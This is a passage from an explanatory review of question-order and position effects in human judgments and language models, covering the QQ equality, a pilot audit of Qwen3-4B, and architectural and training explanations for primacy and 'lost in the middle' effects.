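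| Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | 34.2% and 19.1% |

The equality fails only for the questions about the baseball players. Before each of those questions, the interviewer described the gambling or bribery charges against the player. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality applies only when the earlier question alone changes the context, and here the descriptions changed it too. Their explanation is plausible, but they gave it after the poll's results were public.

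Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested the equality on 72 datasets and found strong support for it (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, 2014). The datasets came from the four Gallup polls, 66 Pew Research Center surveys and two laboratory experiments, according to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014). Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants.

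The equality holds trivially if order has no effect, so surveys with large order effects test it best. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) compared the change in the share answering "yes to A, no to B" with the change in the share answering "no to A, yes to B" across the 70 national surveys. The equality requires these two changes to cancel. The correlation between them was −.82, which suggests that in many surveys both shares changed and the changes largely offset each other.

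Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the probability rules of quantum theory before testing it, and the prediction has no adjustable numbers. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. They represent a belief as an arrow and each question as two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no". The closer the arrow is to an axis, the more likely that answer is, and giving the answer moves the arrow onto that axis.

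In their simplified example, the Clinton axes are at 45 degrees to the Gore axes. The arrow's starting position gives a 70% chance of a "yes" if the Clinton question comes first and a 96% chance if the Gore question does. After either question, the arrow lies halfway between the other question's axes, so half the time the second answer differs from the first. This is true in both orders because the angle between the two sets of axes is the same whichever question comes first.

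### Passing does not reveal the mechanism

A much simpler process can also produce the equality. Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that if people sometimes just repeat their first answer, the equality holds exactly.

Suppose that 50% of people would call Clinton honest if his question came first, and 70% would call Gore honest if his did. On the second question, everyone has a 40% chance of repeating the first answer, and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. Two different answers are then possible only in the 60% of cases without repetition:

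- **Clinton first:** "yes" then "no" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9%, and "no" then "yes" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. The total is 30%.
- **Gore first:** "yes" then "no" has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%, and "no" then "yes" has probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9%. The total is again 30%.

In this example, Clinton's rating rises from 50% to 58% when his question comes second, and Gore's falls from 70% to 62% when his does. These shifts are close to those Gallup found, and the example uses only ordinary probability.

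However, this simple rule can't explain every poll. It implies that a second-place rating always falls between the two first-place ratings. In the poll about racial hostility, the first-place figures were 42% and 46%, but both second-place figures were above 50%. The rule also predicts larger order effects when the two first-place ratings are further apart. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the human data (a correlation of .04).

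*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes a wider class of repetition models that also yield the equality and fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model. The evidence for the regularity in people is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because more general quantum models can violate the equality (Lebedev and Khrennikov, 2018, *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*). The test can therefore show whether a language model's answers follow the same pattern as people's (the third standard for a distinct bias), but not whether they have the same cause (the fourth).

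Asking the first question again after the second could reveal more about the cause. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, objected that people tend to repeat an earlier answer even after an intervening question, and that the standard quantum model can't account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested 325 people and reported support for the quantum prediction that the intervening question makes the original answer less certain.

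Even so, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues accept that the standard model doesn't adequately handle memory of earlier answers (*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, 2025).

### Kang's audit of a language model

A fair test has to let the first answer influence the second. If researchers asked the two questions in separate conversations and multiplied the probabilities, they would be assuming that the answers were independent. Kang instead used a conversation with several turns:

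1. Ask question A and read the model's probabilities for the two permitted answers.
2. Make two copies of the conversation, one in which the model has answered "yes" and one in which it has answered "no", however unlikely either answer was.
3. Ask question B in each copy and read the probabilities again.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that follows it, which gives the shares of all four combinations.
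5. Repeat all this with B first.

The pilot used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with about four billion parameters, and 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from past surveys. Three more used questions from those surveys with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown instead of Clinton and Gore, to check whether the model had memorised published results. The other five were new. One of these was about whether to interview a software engineer with a two-year career gap and whether to interview another who had changed jobs five times in six years.

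For the 13 pairs based on surveys, the model answered "A" or "B". Kang ran each of these pairs twice, with the letters swapped, and averaged the results to offset the label bias described earlier. The model answered the new questions with "yes" or "no".

The model violated the equality on 13 of the 18 pairs. But Kang used a stricter threshold than the one for people, counting any gap above 2 points as a violation because the model's probabilities have no sampling error. In Wang and Busemeyer's two laboratory experiments, gaps of 7.6 and 4.3 points counted as consistent with the equality, because chance could easily produce them with just over 100 people in each order. The stricter threshold matters little for most of the model's violations, since 11 of the 13 were at least 18 points.

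A bigger problem is that the results depended on how the letters were assigned. For the Clinton and Gore pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither result. Swapping the letters changed whether the QQ equality was judged satisfied or violated for four of the 13 pairs.

Kang also compared each gap with the order effects on the two separate answers. The gap wasn't clearly larger than the two effects combined in any pair, though two pairs were too close to call. An ordinary influence of the first question on the second could therefore account for nearly all the violations, but the pilot doesn't show what produced them.

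### Saturation

For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put over 99% probability on one answer in more than half of the measurements. Kang called such pairs saturated.

Kang then told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey. Seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated, though the answers themselves changed a great deal. On one pair, q went from −0.01 to −1.00, which means the two answers now always matched in one order and always differed in the other.

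Saturation can hide an order effect or exaggerate it. Suppose an earlier question multiplies the odds of a "yes" by ten. A model that starts at 50% moves to 91%, but one that starts at 99% moves only to 99.9%. If the earlier question instead pushes a model from a nearly certain "no" to a nearly certain "yes", the shift is close to 100 points, which hardly ever happens in a poll.

If every answer is certain, the two answers either always differ or never differ in a given order, so q in the QQ equality can only be −1, 0 or 1. A model that says "yes" to everything gets q = 0 and passes. One of the pairs that passed in the pilot was not much more informative. In one order, the model said "yes" to both questions 39% of the time and "no" to both 61% of the time. In the other order, it always said "no" to both. The two answers never differed from each other in either order, so the model satisfied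 the equality despite a large order effect, as would a model that always copied its first answer.

A saturated model is also hard to compare with a poll, because people may disagree even if each is almost as certain as Qwen was. Suppose half the respondents would give different answers about Clinton and Gore only when asked about Clinton first, and the other half only when asked about Gore first. Each respondent would violate the equality, but the poll would satisfy it exactly, because 50% would give different answers in each order.

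This is hard to rule out because each person answers in only one order. The human evidence is therefore about groups, while Kang tested something closer to a single respondent, so the model's 13 violations don't show that it lacks a regularity that individual people have.

The pilot wasn't designed to find out why the answers were so certain. Kang suggests that training a model to be a helpful assistant may encourage definite answers, that the letters may have biased the model towards one option, or that it may really have had strong views on some questions. A simple measurement error is less likely, because in spot checks on two pairs the model's sampled answers agreed with the probabilities Kang had read.

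### Getting a usable spread of answers

Raising the temperature widens the spread of a model's answers, but sampling the same model more often doesn't. By the formula given earlier, an answer with a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 falls to about 91% at temperature 3. But the researcher would then be choosing the spread, and that choice could change q.

A mixture of different respondents is closer to what a poll measures, and Kang suggests combining many personas or many models. The pilot was a poor test of this idea because its persona was an *average* American. If 57% of Americans would say "yes", a model could reasonably give "yes" as the average American's answer every time. A better test would use hundreds of personas with different ages, politics and backgrounds. Even these might not be enough, since the equality concerns how people combine two answers, and Williams and colleagues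 found that personas failed to reproduce the correlations between people's answers.

For the equality to hold, the mix of personas must also be the same in both orders. Suppose one group of personas answers the two questions differently 20% of the time and another group does so 60% of the time, whichever question comes first. An equal mix gives 40% in both orders. If the first group makes up 80% of the sample in one order and 20% in the other, the totals are 28% and 52%, and the equality fails although each group satisfies it. Violations in opposite directions by different groups can also cancel out, so Kang recommends reporting each group's results as well as the total.

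Researchers could also test models that have not yet been trained as assistants, since their probabilities are often less extreme, or let models answer in their own words. These tests could show whether the saturation comes from the assistant training or from the forced choice between two letters, though neither would create a population of respondents.

Kang found no earlier test of the equality on language models that kept the first answer in the conversation, and there appears to have been no larger one since. If a provider doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, researchers would have to estimate them by sampling. If the two questions got different answers about 22% of the time, as in the Clinton and Gore poll, researchers would need roughly 3,300 conversations in each order to measure q to within 2 points.

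Another human regularity may be easier to test on a model that gives near-certain answers. In *Dwelling on the bad*, Burns, Pothos and White (2025) reanalysed three published studies, ran two new experiments, and found that a negative item affects people's response to a later positive one more than the reverse. The test compares ratings of each item alone with ratings after an item of the opposite kind. A model that always rates a positive item 6 alone and 4 after a negative item would show a measurable shift, even though its answer was certain both times.

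## Looking for the cause in models and in people

People and models can show the same order effect for different reasons. A taster may choose the last of five wines because its flavour is freshest in memory, while a model may choose the last of five résumés because that text is closest to the question. Under the fourth standard, the model's bias would then count as distinct, even if the choices look identical. Researchers can rarely identify the cause from choices alone, so they have to change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the effect changes with it.

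### Memory, early stopping and repeated comparison in people

People who hear a list of words and then recall as many as they can usually remember the beginning and the end best. A common explanation is that they had time to rehearse the early words and still have the last ones in mind. If people also remember the first and last options in a choice best, they can think of more reasons to pick those options. Forgetting can also affect choice by making a half-forgotten option seem average, as in Li and Epley's account described earlier.

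Some evidence counts against memory as the main cause. In the song contests that Bruine de Bruin studied, later performers did better even when juries scored each song straight after hearing it. Canic and Pachur therefore proposed testing the memory explanation more directly by giving people a distracting task after the last option and seeing whether their preference for that option weakens.

*Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* reports an experiment of this kind, in which people saw a sequence of artworks and selected their favourites. A distracting task between the artworks weakened the preference for early ones, and a delay with a distracting task after the last artwork weakened the preference for late ones. Distraction at these points has the same effects on memory for lists, so the results are good evidence that memory contributes to order effects in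 choice. The evidence is weaker for the early artworks, because a task between artworks could also stop people from comparing each new artwork with an earlier favourite. Those comparisons could already be over by the time people do a task after the last artwork.

Another explanation is that people stop at the first option that is good enough. If 40% of options meet a reader's standard, the reader picks the first option 40% of the time, the second 24% (0.6 × 0.4) and the third 14%. This could explain why people favoured the top of a list of 48 songs. It could also explain part of the shift with quality, because when every option is poor, the reader reaches the end without accepting any, and the first option loses its advantage. But it doesn't explain why the last of several poor options would have an advantage.

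A third explanation is that people compare each new option with their current favourite. Mantonakis and colleagues proposed this for their wine tasters, and Canic and Pachur turned it into a formula. The first option starts as the favourite, and a new option replaces the current favourite with probability

p(new) = (1 − π) × Q(new) ÷ (Q(new) + Q(old))

where Q is an option's quality and π is inertia, the probability of keeping the favourite without comparing the two. For five equally good options, the formula gives these final choices:

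| Inertia | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The last option has an advantage because it has to win only one comparison. The first has an advantage only if inertia is high enough to keep it ahead in every comparison. Mantonakis and colleagues found that 70% of people chose the first of two identical wines, which is the share an inertia of 0.4 would produce. With five wines, the same inertia would make 30% choose the last, which is about the share of knowledgeable tasters who did. Less knowledgeable tasters favoured only the first wine, which suggests higher inertia, or inertia that grows as the tasting goes on.

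Canic and Pachur simulated 96 combinations of inertia, sequence length and differences in quality, running each 100,000 times. Without inertia, the first option never had an advantage, even though it always started as the favourite. When the options differed in quality, the first option's advantage grew. These simulations show what would happen if people followed the simulated process. The human results that fit them, such as the stronger primacy among poorly informed voters, were already known.

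The formula can't explain the shift with quality. It depends only on the ratio of the two qualities, so two equally good options and two equally bad ones give the same result.

### The experiment on covert comparison

In *Order matters*, Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) tested whether people start comparing options before anyone asks them to choose. In three experiments, a total of 92 people rated how much they liked items such as snacks, films and albums. They then looked through sets of three to six of these items, one at a time, and picked a favourite from each set. The researchers used the ratings to balance where the highest-rated item appeared.

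In their model, people silently compare each new item with the best one so far. The winner then gains some value and the loser loses some. A good item that comes early can win several comparisons and gain value each time, so people should choose it more often than if it came last. Participants did choose the best item more often when it came earlier.

The benefit depends on the item being good enough to win, so this effect differs from a general preference for whatever comes first. Hu and colleagues compared their model with three others, in which people choose by value alone, memory gives each position a fixed bonus, or losing items drop out. Their model explained the choices best when participants could not look at earlier items again, or had to spend time to do so.

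In the remaining experiment, all the items reappeared together before the choice, and the model no longer had this advantage. Someone reading two résumés on one page is in much the same position, since they can look back with almost no effort. Silent comparison may therefore explain choices among wines or interviews better than choices among written options, which are the closest human match for a prompt.

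### How attention can favour early or nearby text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token and updates it in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each representation. A built-in rule called the causal mask restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. The model then predicts the next token from the last token's representation.

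Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this restriction favours early text. Take a prompt of three tokens, each of which draws equally on every token available to it. After one layer, the last token's representation contains a third of each. But the second token's representation is now half made up of the first token, while the first token's contains only itself. In the second layer, the last token therefore receives information about the first token by three routes, and the first token's share is

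1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 61%

This share rises toward 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't reach that extreme, and Wu and colleagues left the reason as an open problem.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections, which add the result of attention to a token's old representation instead of replacing it. This preserves much of the last token's own information. The table shows the three-token example when each new representation is half the old one and half the result of attention.

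| Layers | Shares of first, middle and last token, attention only | Shares with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share after two or three layers, which gives a U-shaped curve.

Position encodings, which tell the network where tokens are, can also favour nearby text. One method subtracts an amount m from a token's attention score for each token of distance, so that attention falls by a factor of e^m per token. Wu and colleagues show that after t layers, influence peaks at a distance of about

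t ÷ (e^m − 1) tokens

If attention halves with each token of distance, the peak is about 12 tokens back after 12 layers and 48 tokens back after 48 layers. The peak moves towards recent text when attention declines more steeply, and towards early text when the model has more layers. Rotary encoding, a common alternative, weakens attention with distance more gradually.

To see whether these tendencies affect answers, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the label that matched an item among eight. Even when the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training examples, deeper networks favoured early positions more, so architecture alone was enough to produce primacy in these small networks. Position encodings reduced that bias. Accuracy followed a U-shape only when the training examples favoured the first and last positions and the network had position encodings.

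Measurements in full language models support the view that architecture contributes to order effects. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted how much each part of a text would influence the last position in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Their average error was 0.62 with attention alone, and about as large when they gave residual connections a fixed weight of one half in every layer. It fell to 0.09 when they estimated the weight separately for each layer from the model's internal activity. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports a U-shaped pattern of influence across positions in Qwen2 and GPT-2 with random weights, before any training. Removing Qwen2's rotary encoding made almost no difference. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the most influential position was about 100 times as influential as the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times as influential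 after it.

Influence in these studies mostly means how much a small change to one token would affect the model's final representation. As Chowdhury also points out, it doesn't measure whether the model finds the right fact or chooses the right applicant.

The pattern may differ in short prompts. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured the influence of preceding words in windows of up to 50 words. The nearest words' share of the influence grew with each layer, while the earliest words' share was small and shrank. A question about two colours is roughly that short, yet GPT-4o-mini almost always picked the first of two Ideal colours. The early advantage predicted for deep networks is therefore a doubtful explanation for that choice.

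### The dispute over "lost in the middle"

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models often answered questions about a long set of documents less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". Accuracy varies with position in a similar way in human memory, and *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern when models recalled facts. Models of every size tested showed an advantage for early facts, but only some showed one for late facts.

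Human forgetting can't be the cause in a model, because its input still contains every document when it answers.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the curve could still arise for the same reason in people and models. Some psychologists hold that human memory favours recent events because people are more likely to need information about them again. Starting from the beginning may also be the best strategy for someone who has to recall a whole list. A model trained on tasks with the same demands could develop the same curve without forgetting anything.

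To test this, they trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, with no ordinary text. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order had near-perfect recall and tended to start from the beginning, as people do. Training models to recall only the last few words, up to seven, produced a recency effect. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall followed a U-shape. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but sometimes began at the start of the list and sometimes near the end.

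Architecture also mattered. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, developed primacy when it learned to recall whole lists, but T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every token draw on earlier and later ones, did not. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted layers containing attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. This removed the primacy effect but had no significant effect when models had to recall only the last few words. The intervention was crude, since it disrupted whole layers and reduced recall of the rest of the list.

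These results and Chowdhury's each count against a strong version of the other's explanation. If a U-shape exists before training, the demands of training can't be its only cause. But if models trained to recall whole lists remember the middle almost perfectly, the architecture doesn't make poor recall of the middle inevitable, at least in lists of 64 words. Most likely, the architecture makes some positions easier to use, and training determines how much that affects recall.

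Salvatore and colleagues show that these demands can produce the curve, but they don't show that ordinary training text imposes them. Researchers could check this by measuring how often predicting the next word depends on information at each distance back in the text. Earlier researchers made a similar measurement for people and found that forgetting follows the rate at which information recurs in news articles and emails.

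Even if the demands on people and models match, whether the bias counts as distinct depends on what "cause" means. People and models would favour the ends of a text for a similar reason but by different procedures. If we compare procedures instead of hardware, as advised, the bias would still pass the fourth standard. Someone who cares about why the procedure developed could reasonably say that it fails.

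### A place in the text or a place among the options

"Lost in the middle" is about finding information. Choosing between applicants also requires comparing them, so a model could use both résumés fully and still favour the one listed first.

An option's place in the order and its distance from the surrounding text usually change together. Moving Ana's résumé from first to second changes its place in the order, but also brings it closer to the question at the end. The judges that Zarei and colleagues tested usually favoured the summary next to the article, so their bias depended on the surrounding text as well as on which summary came first.

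In the long lists that Lin and colleagues tested, an option's position among the others seemed to matter more than the amount of text. Accuracy fell steadily as they added options, but adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did not cause the same steady fall. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options, but both mostly chose early ones. So an option can receive plenty of attention and still have little effect on the choice.

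Lin and colleagues also recorded which wrong option a model favoured before they added the correct one. The later in the list they inserted the correct option, the more often the model still chose its original favourite. This resembles inertia in people, but if inertia is constant, Canic and Pachur's formula predicts the opposite, that a strong option does better near the end because fewer options come after it. To match the model's choices, inertia would have to increase along the list. Even then, only the behaviour would match, because nobody has shown that the model keeps a current favourite as it processes the options.

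Fitch ruled out a simpler explanation for Gemma's preference for the first of two documents, which was that the model copied phrases such as "is Agile" from them. If copying were the cause, removing these phrases should have reduced the preference, but under neutral headings it increased it. Coming first multiplied the odds of a recommendation by about 2.6 with the phrases and 5.9 without them. The preference was stronger when the two documents had identical wording apart from the recommended word.

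Order effects also depend on what the options contain. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that model judges given two identical answers declared a tie every time. The order affected their verdicts only when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. Allowing ties may have hidden a slight preference for one position, but these judges were not choosing by position alone.

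An order effect that depends on content can still have an architectural cause. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* found that the influence of each position was nearly the same across texts, with correlations above .99. A fixed profile like this could produce a bias that reverses with quality, because in the sensation-weighting model described earlier, a fixed difference in weight between the first and second options is enough to cause the reversal.

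The same model could explain GPT-4o-mini's preference for the middle résumé if the middle has the lowest weight. That would connect the preference with "lost in the middle", even though that effect is a failure to use the middle. The explanation is untested, and evidence from short texts counts against it. There, the nearest text had the most influence, which would give the second of two options more weight and reverse the predicted shift.

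### Pretraining and later training

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and often on human ratings. A bias could come from any of these stages.

Some researchers think that models learn order effects from human writing. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) trained networks without human text, and they still developed a primacy effect. The models that learned only lists of random nouns did too. So human writing isn't needed for primacy in memory, although it could still strengthen primacy in choices.

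The same paper argues that transformers have no built-in way to represent order apart from position encodings, so their primacy must come from the training data or the task. But Wu and colleagues proved that the causal mask treats early and late tokens differently even without position encodings, so this conclusion doesn't follow.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as framing and anchoring, and checked which models had similar patterns of bias.

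Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the groups separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

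Fine-tuning still changed the biases considerably. On one test of whether believable conclusions sway judgments of logic, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero before fine-tuning and −0.32 and 0.50, respectively, afterwards. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most models kept the direction of bias typical of their pretrained base. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of this bias, while fine-tuning strengthened it.

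This is only indirect evidence about order effects, because the study does not name any among its biases. "Pretraining" here also includes differences in architecture as well as training text. OLMo uses a causal mask throughout, while T5's encoder does not, and that difference could matter more for order than for framing. The comparison of Llama 2 with Mistral avoids this problem because both use a causal mask. Running the swap test on all these models would show whether order effects follow the same pattern.

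As described earlier, the preview and the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured different rows, so later training may be able to reverse a position bias. But Google may have changed more than the fine-tuning between the two versions.

### Switching off part of the bias

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for the cause inside the network by editing the internal activity of 41 judge models and checking whether the verdicts changed. Attention in each layer is divided among units called heads. Switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one set of questions also reduced the bias by 51% on other sets.

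Intervening on these heads changed the verdicts, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between attention and choice. But around half the bias remained, so the heads are only part of the cause. The result also doesn't show where the heads' behaviour came from. Training could have produced it, with the causal mask making it easier to learn.

A common shortcut ranks components by their estimated direct contribution to the output. This ranking correlated at only .31 with the effect of switching the components off, so it would have led researchers to the wrong ones. About 82% of the biased effect passed through other parts of the network before reaching the output.

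A judge can also give the wrong verdict even when its internal activity contains the information needed for the right one. On a test where the better-looking answer is worse, 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. A simple classifier trained on the judges' internal activity agreed 84.6% of the time, and still agreed 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. This supports the distinction between competence and performance, although it doesn't show that the judges used that information.

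Changing the architecture can remove more of the bias. Khan and L gave Laya a layout in which every option starts at the same position, and this almost eliminated its preference for options in certain places. People have no equivalent of that layout, so the result is the clearest evidence of a machine-specific cause. But Laya scores options instead of writing answers, and the retraining could have contributed to the change.

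### Predictions for new tasks

The explanations for models make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run on a preference for the first option:

| Change | If the architecture is the cause | If models learned it from human writing |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the same text without a causal mask | The preference weakens | The preference remains |
| Train on artificial data in which order carries no information | The preference remains | The preference disappears |
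| Move all the options further from the question, in the same order | The preference may change | The preference remains |
| Call the list a ranking, then call it alphabetical | The preference is the same for both | The preference is stronger for the ranking |

The last test is the easiest to run because it only requires changing the prompt. It also works on people, who may have learned from the same rankings. But a model could have learned how rankings work and still have an architectural bias, so researchers should measure how much of the order preference remains when the list is alphabetical.

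Researchers could also compare models with people by putting irrelevant text between the options or after the last one, where the distracting tasks came in the experiment with artworks. If text between the options weakened a model's primacy, the model would be behaving like a person whose rehearsal or comparisons had been interrupted. A weaker recency effect after text at the end would be weaker evidence about the cause, because forgetting would produce that result in people, but in a model a position encoding that favours nearby text could produce it without any forgetting.

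Switching off attention heads would be more informative about the shift with quality. Researchers could find the heads that make a model favour the first of two good résumés, switch them off, and then give the model two weak résumés. If a single difference in weight causes both preferences, the preference for the second weak résumé should shrink too. If it stays the same, the two preferences have at least partly separate causes, and sensation weighting is the wrong explanation for the model even though it describes the choices well.
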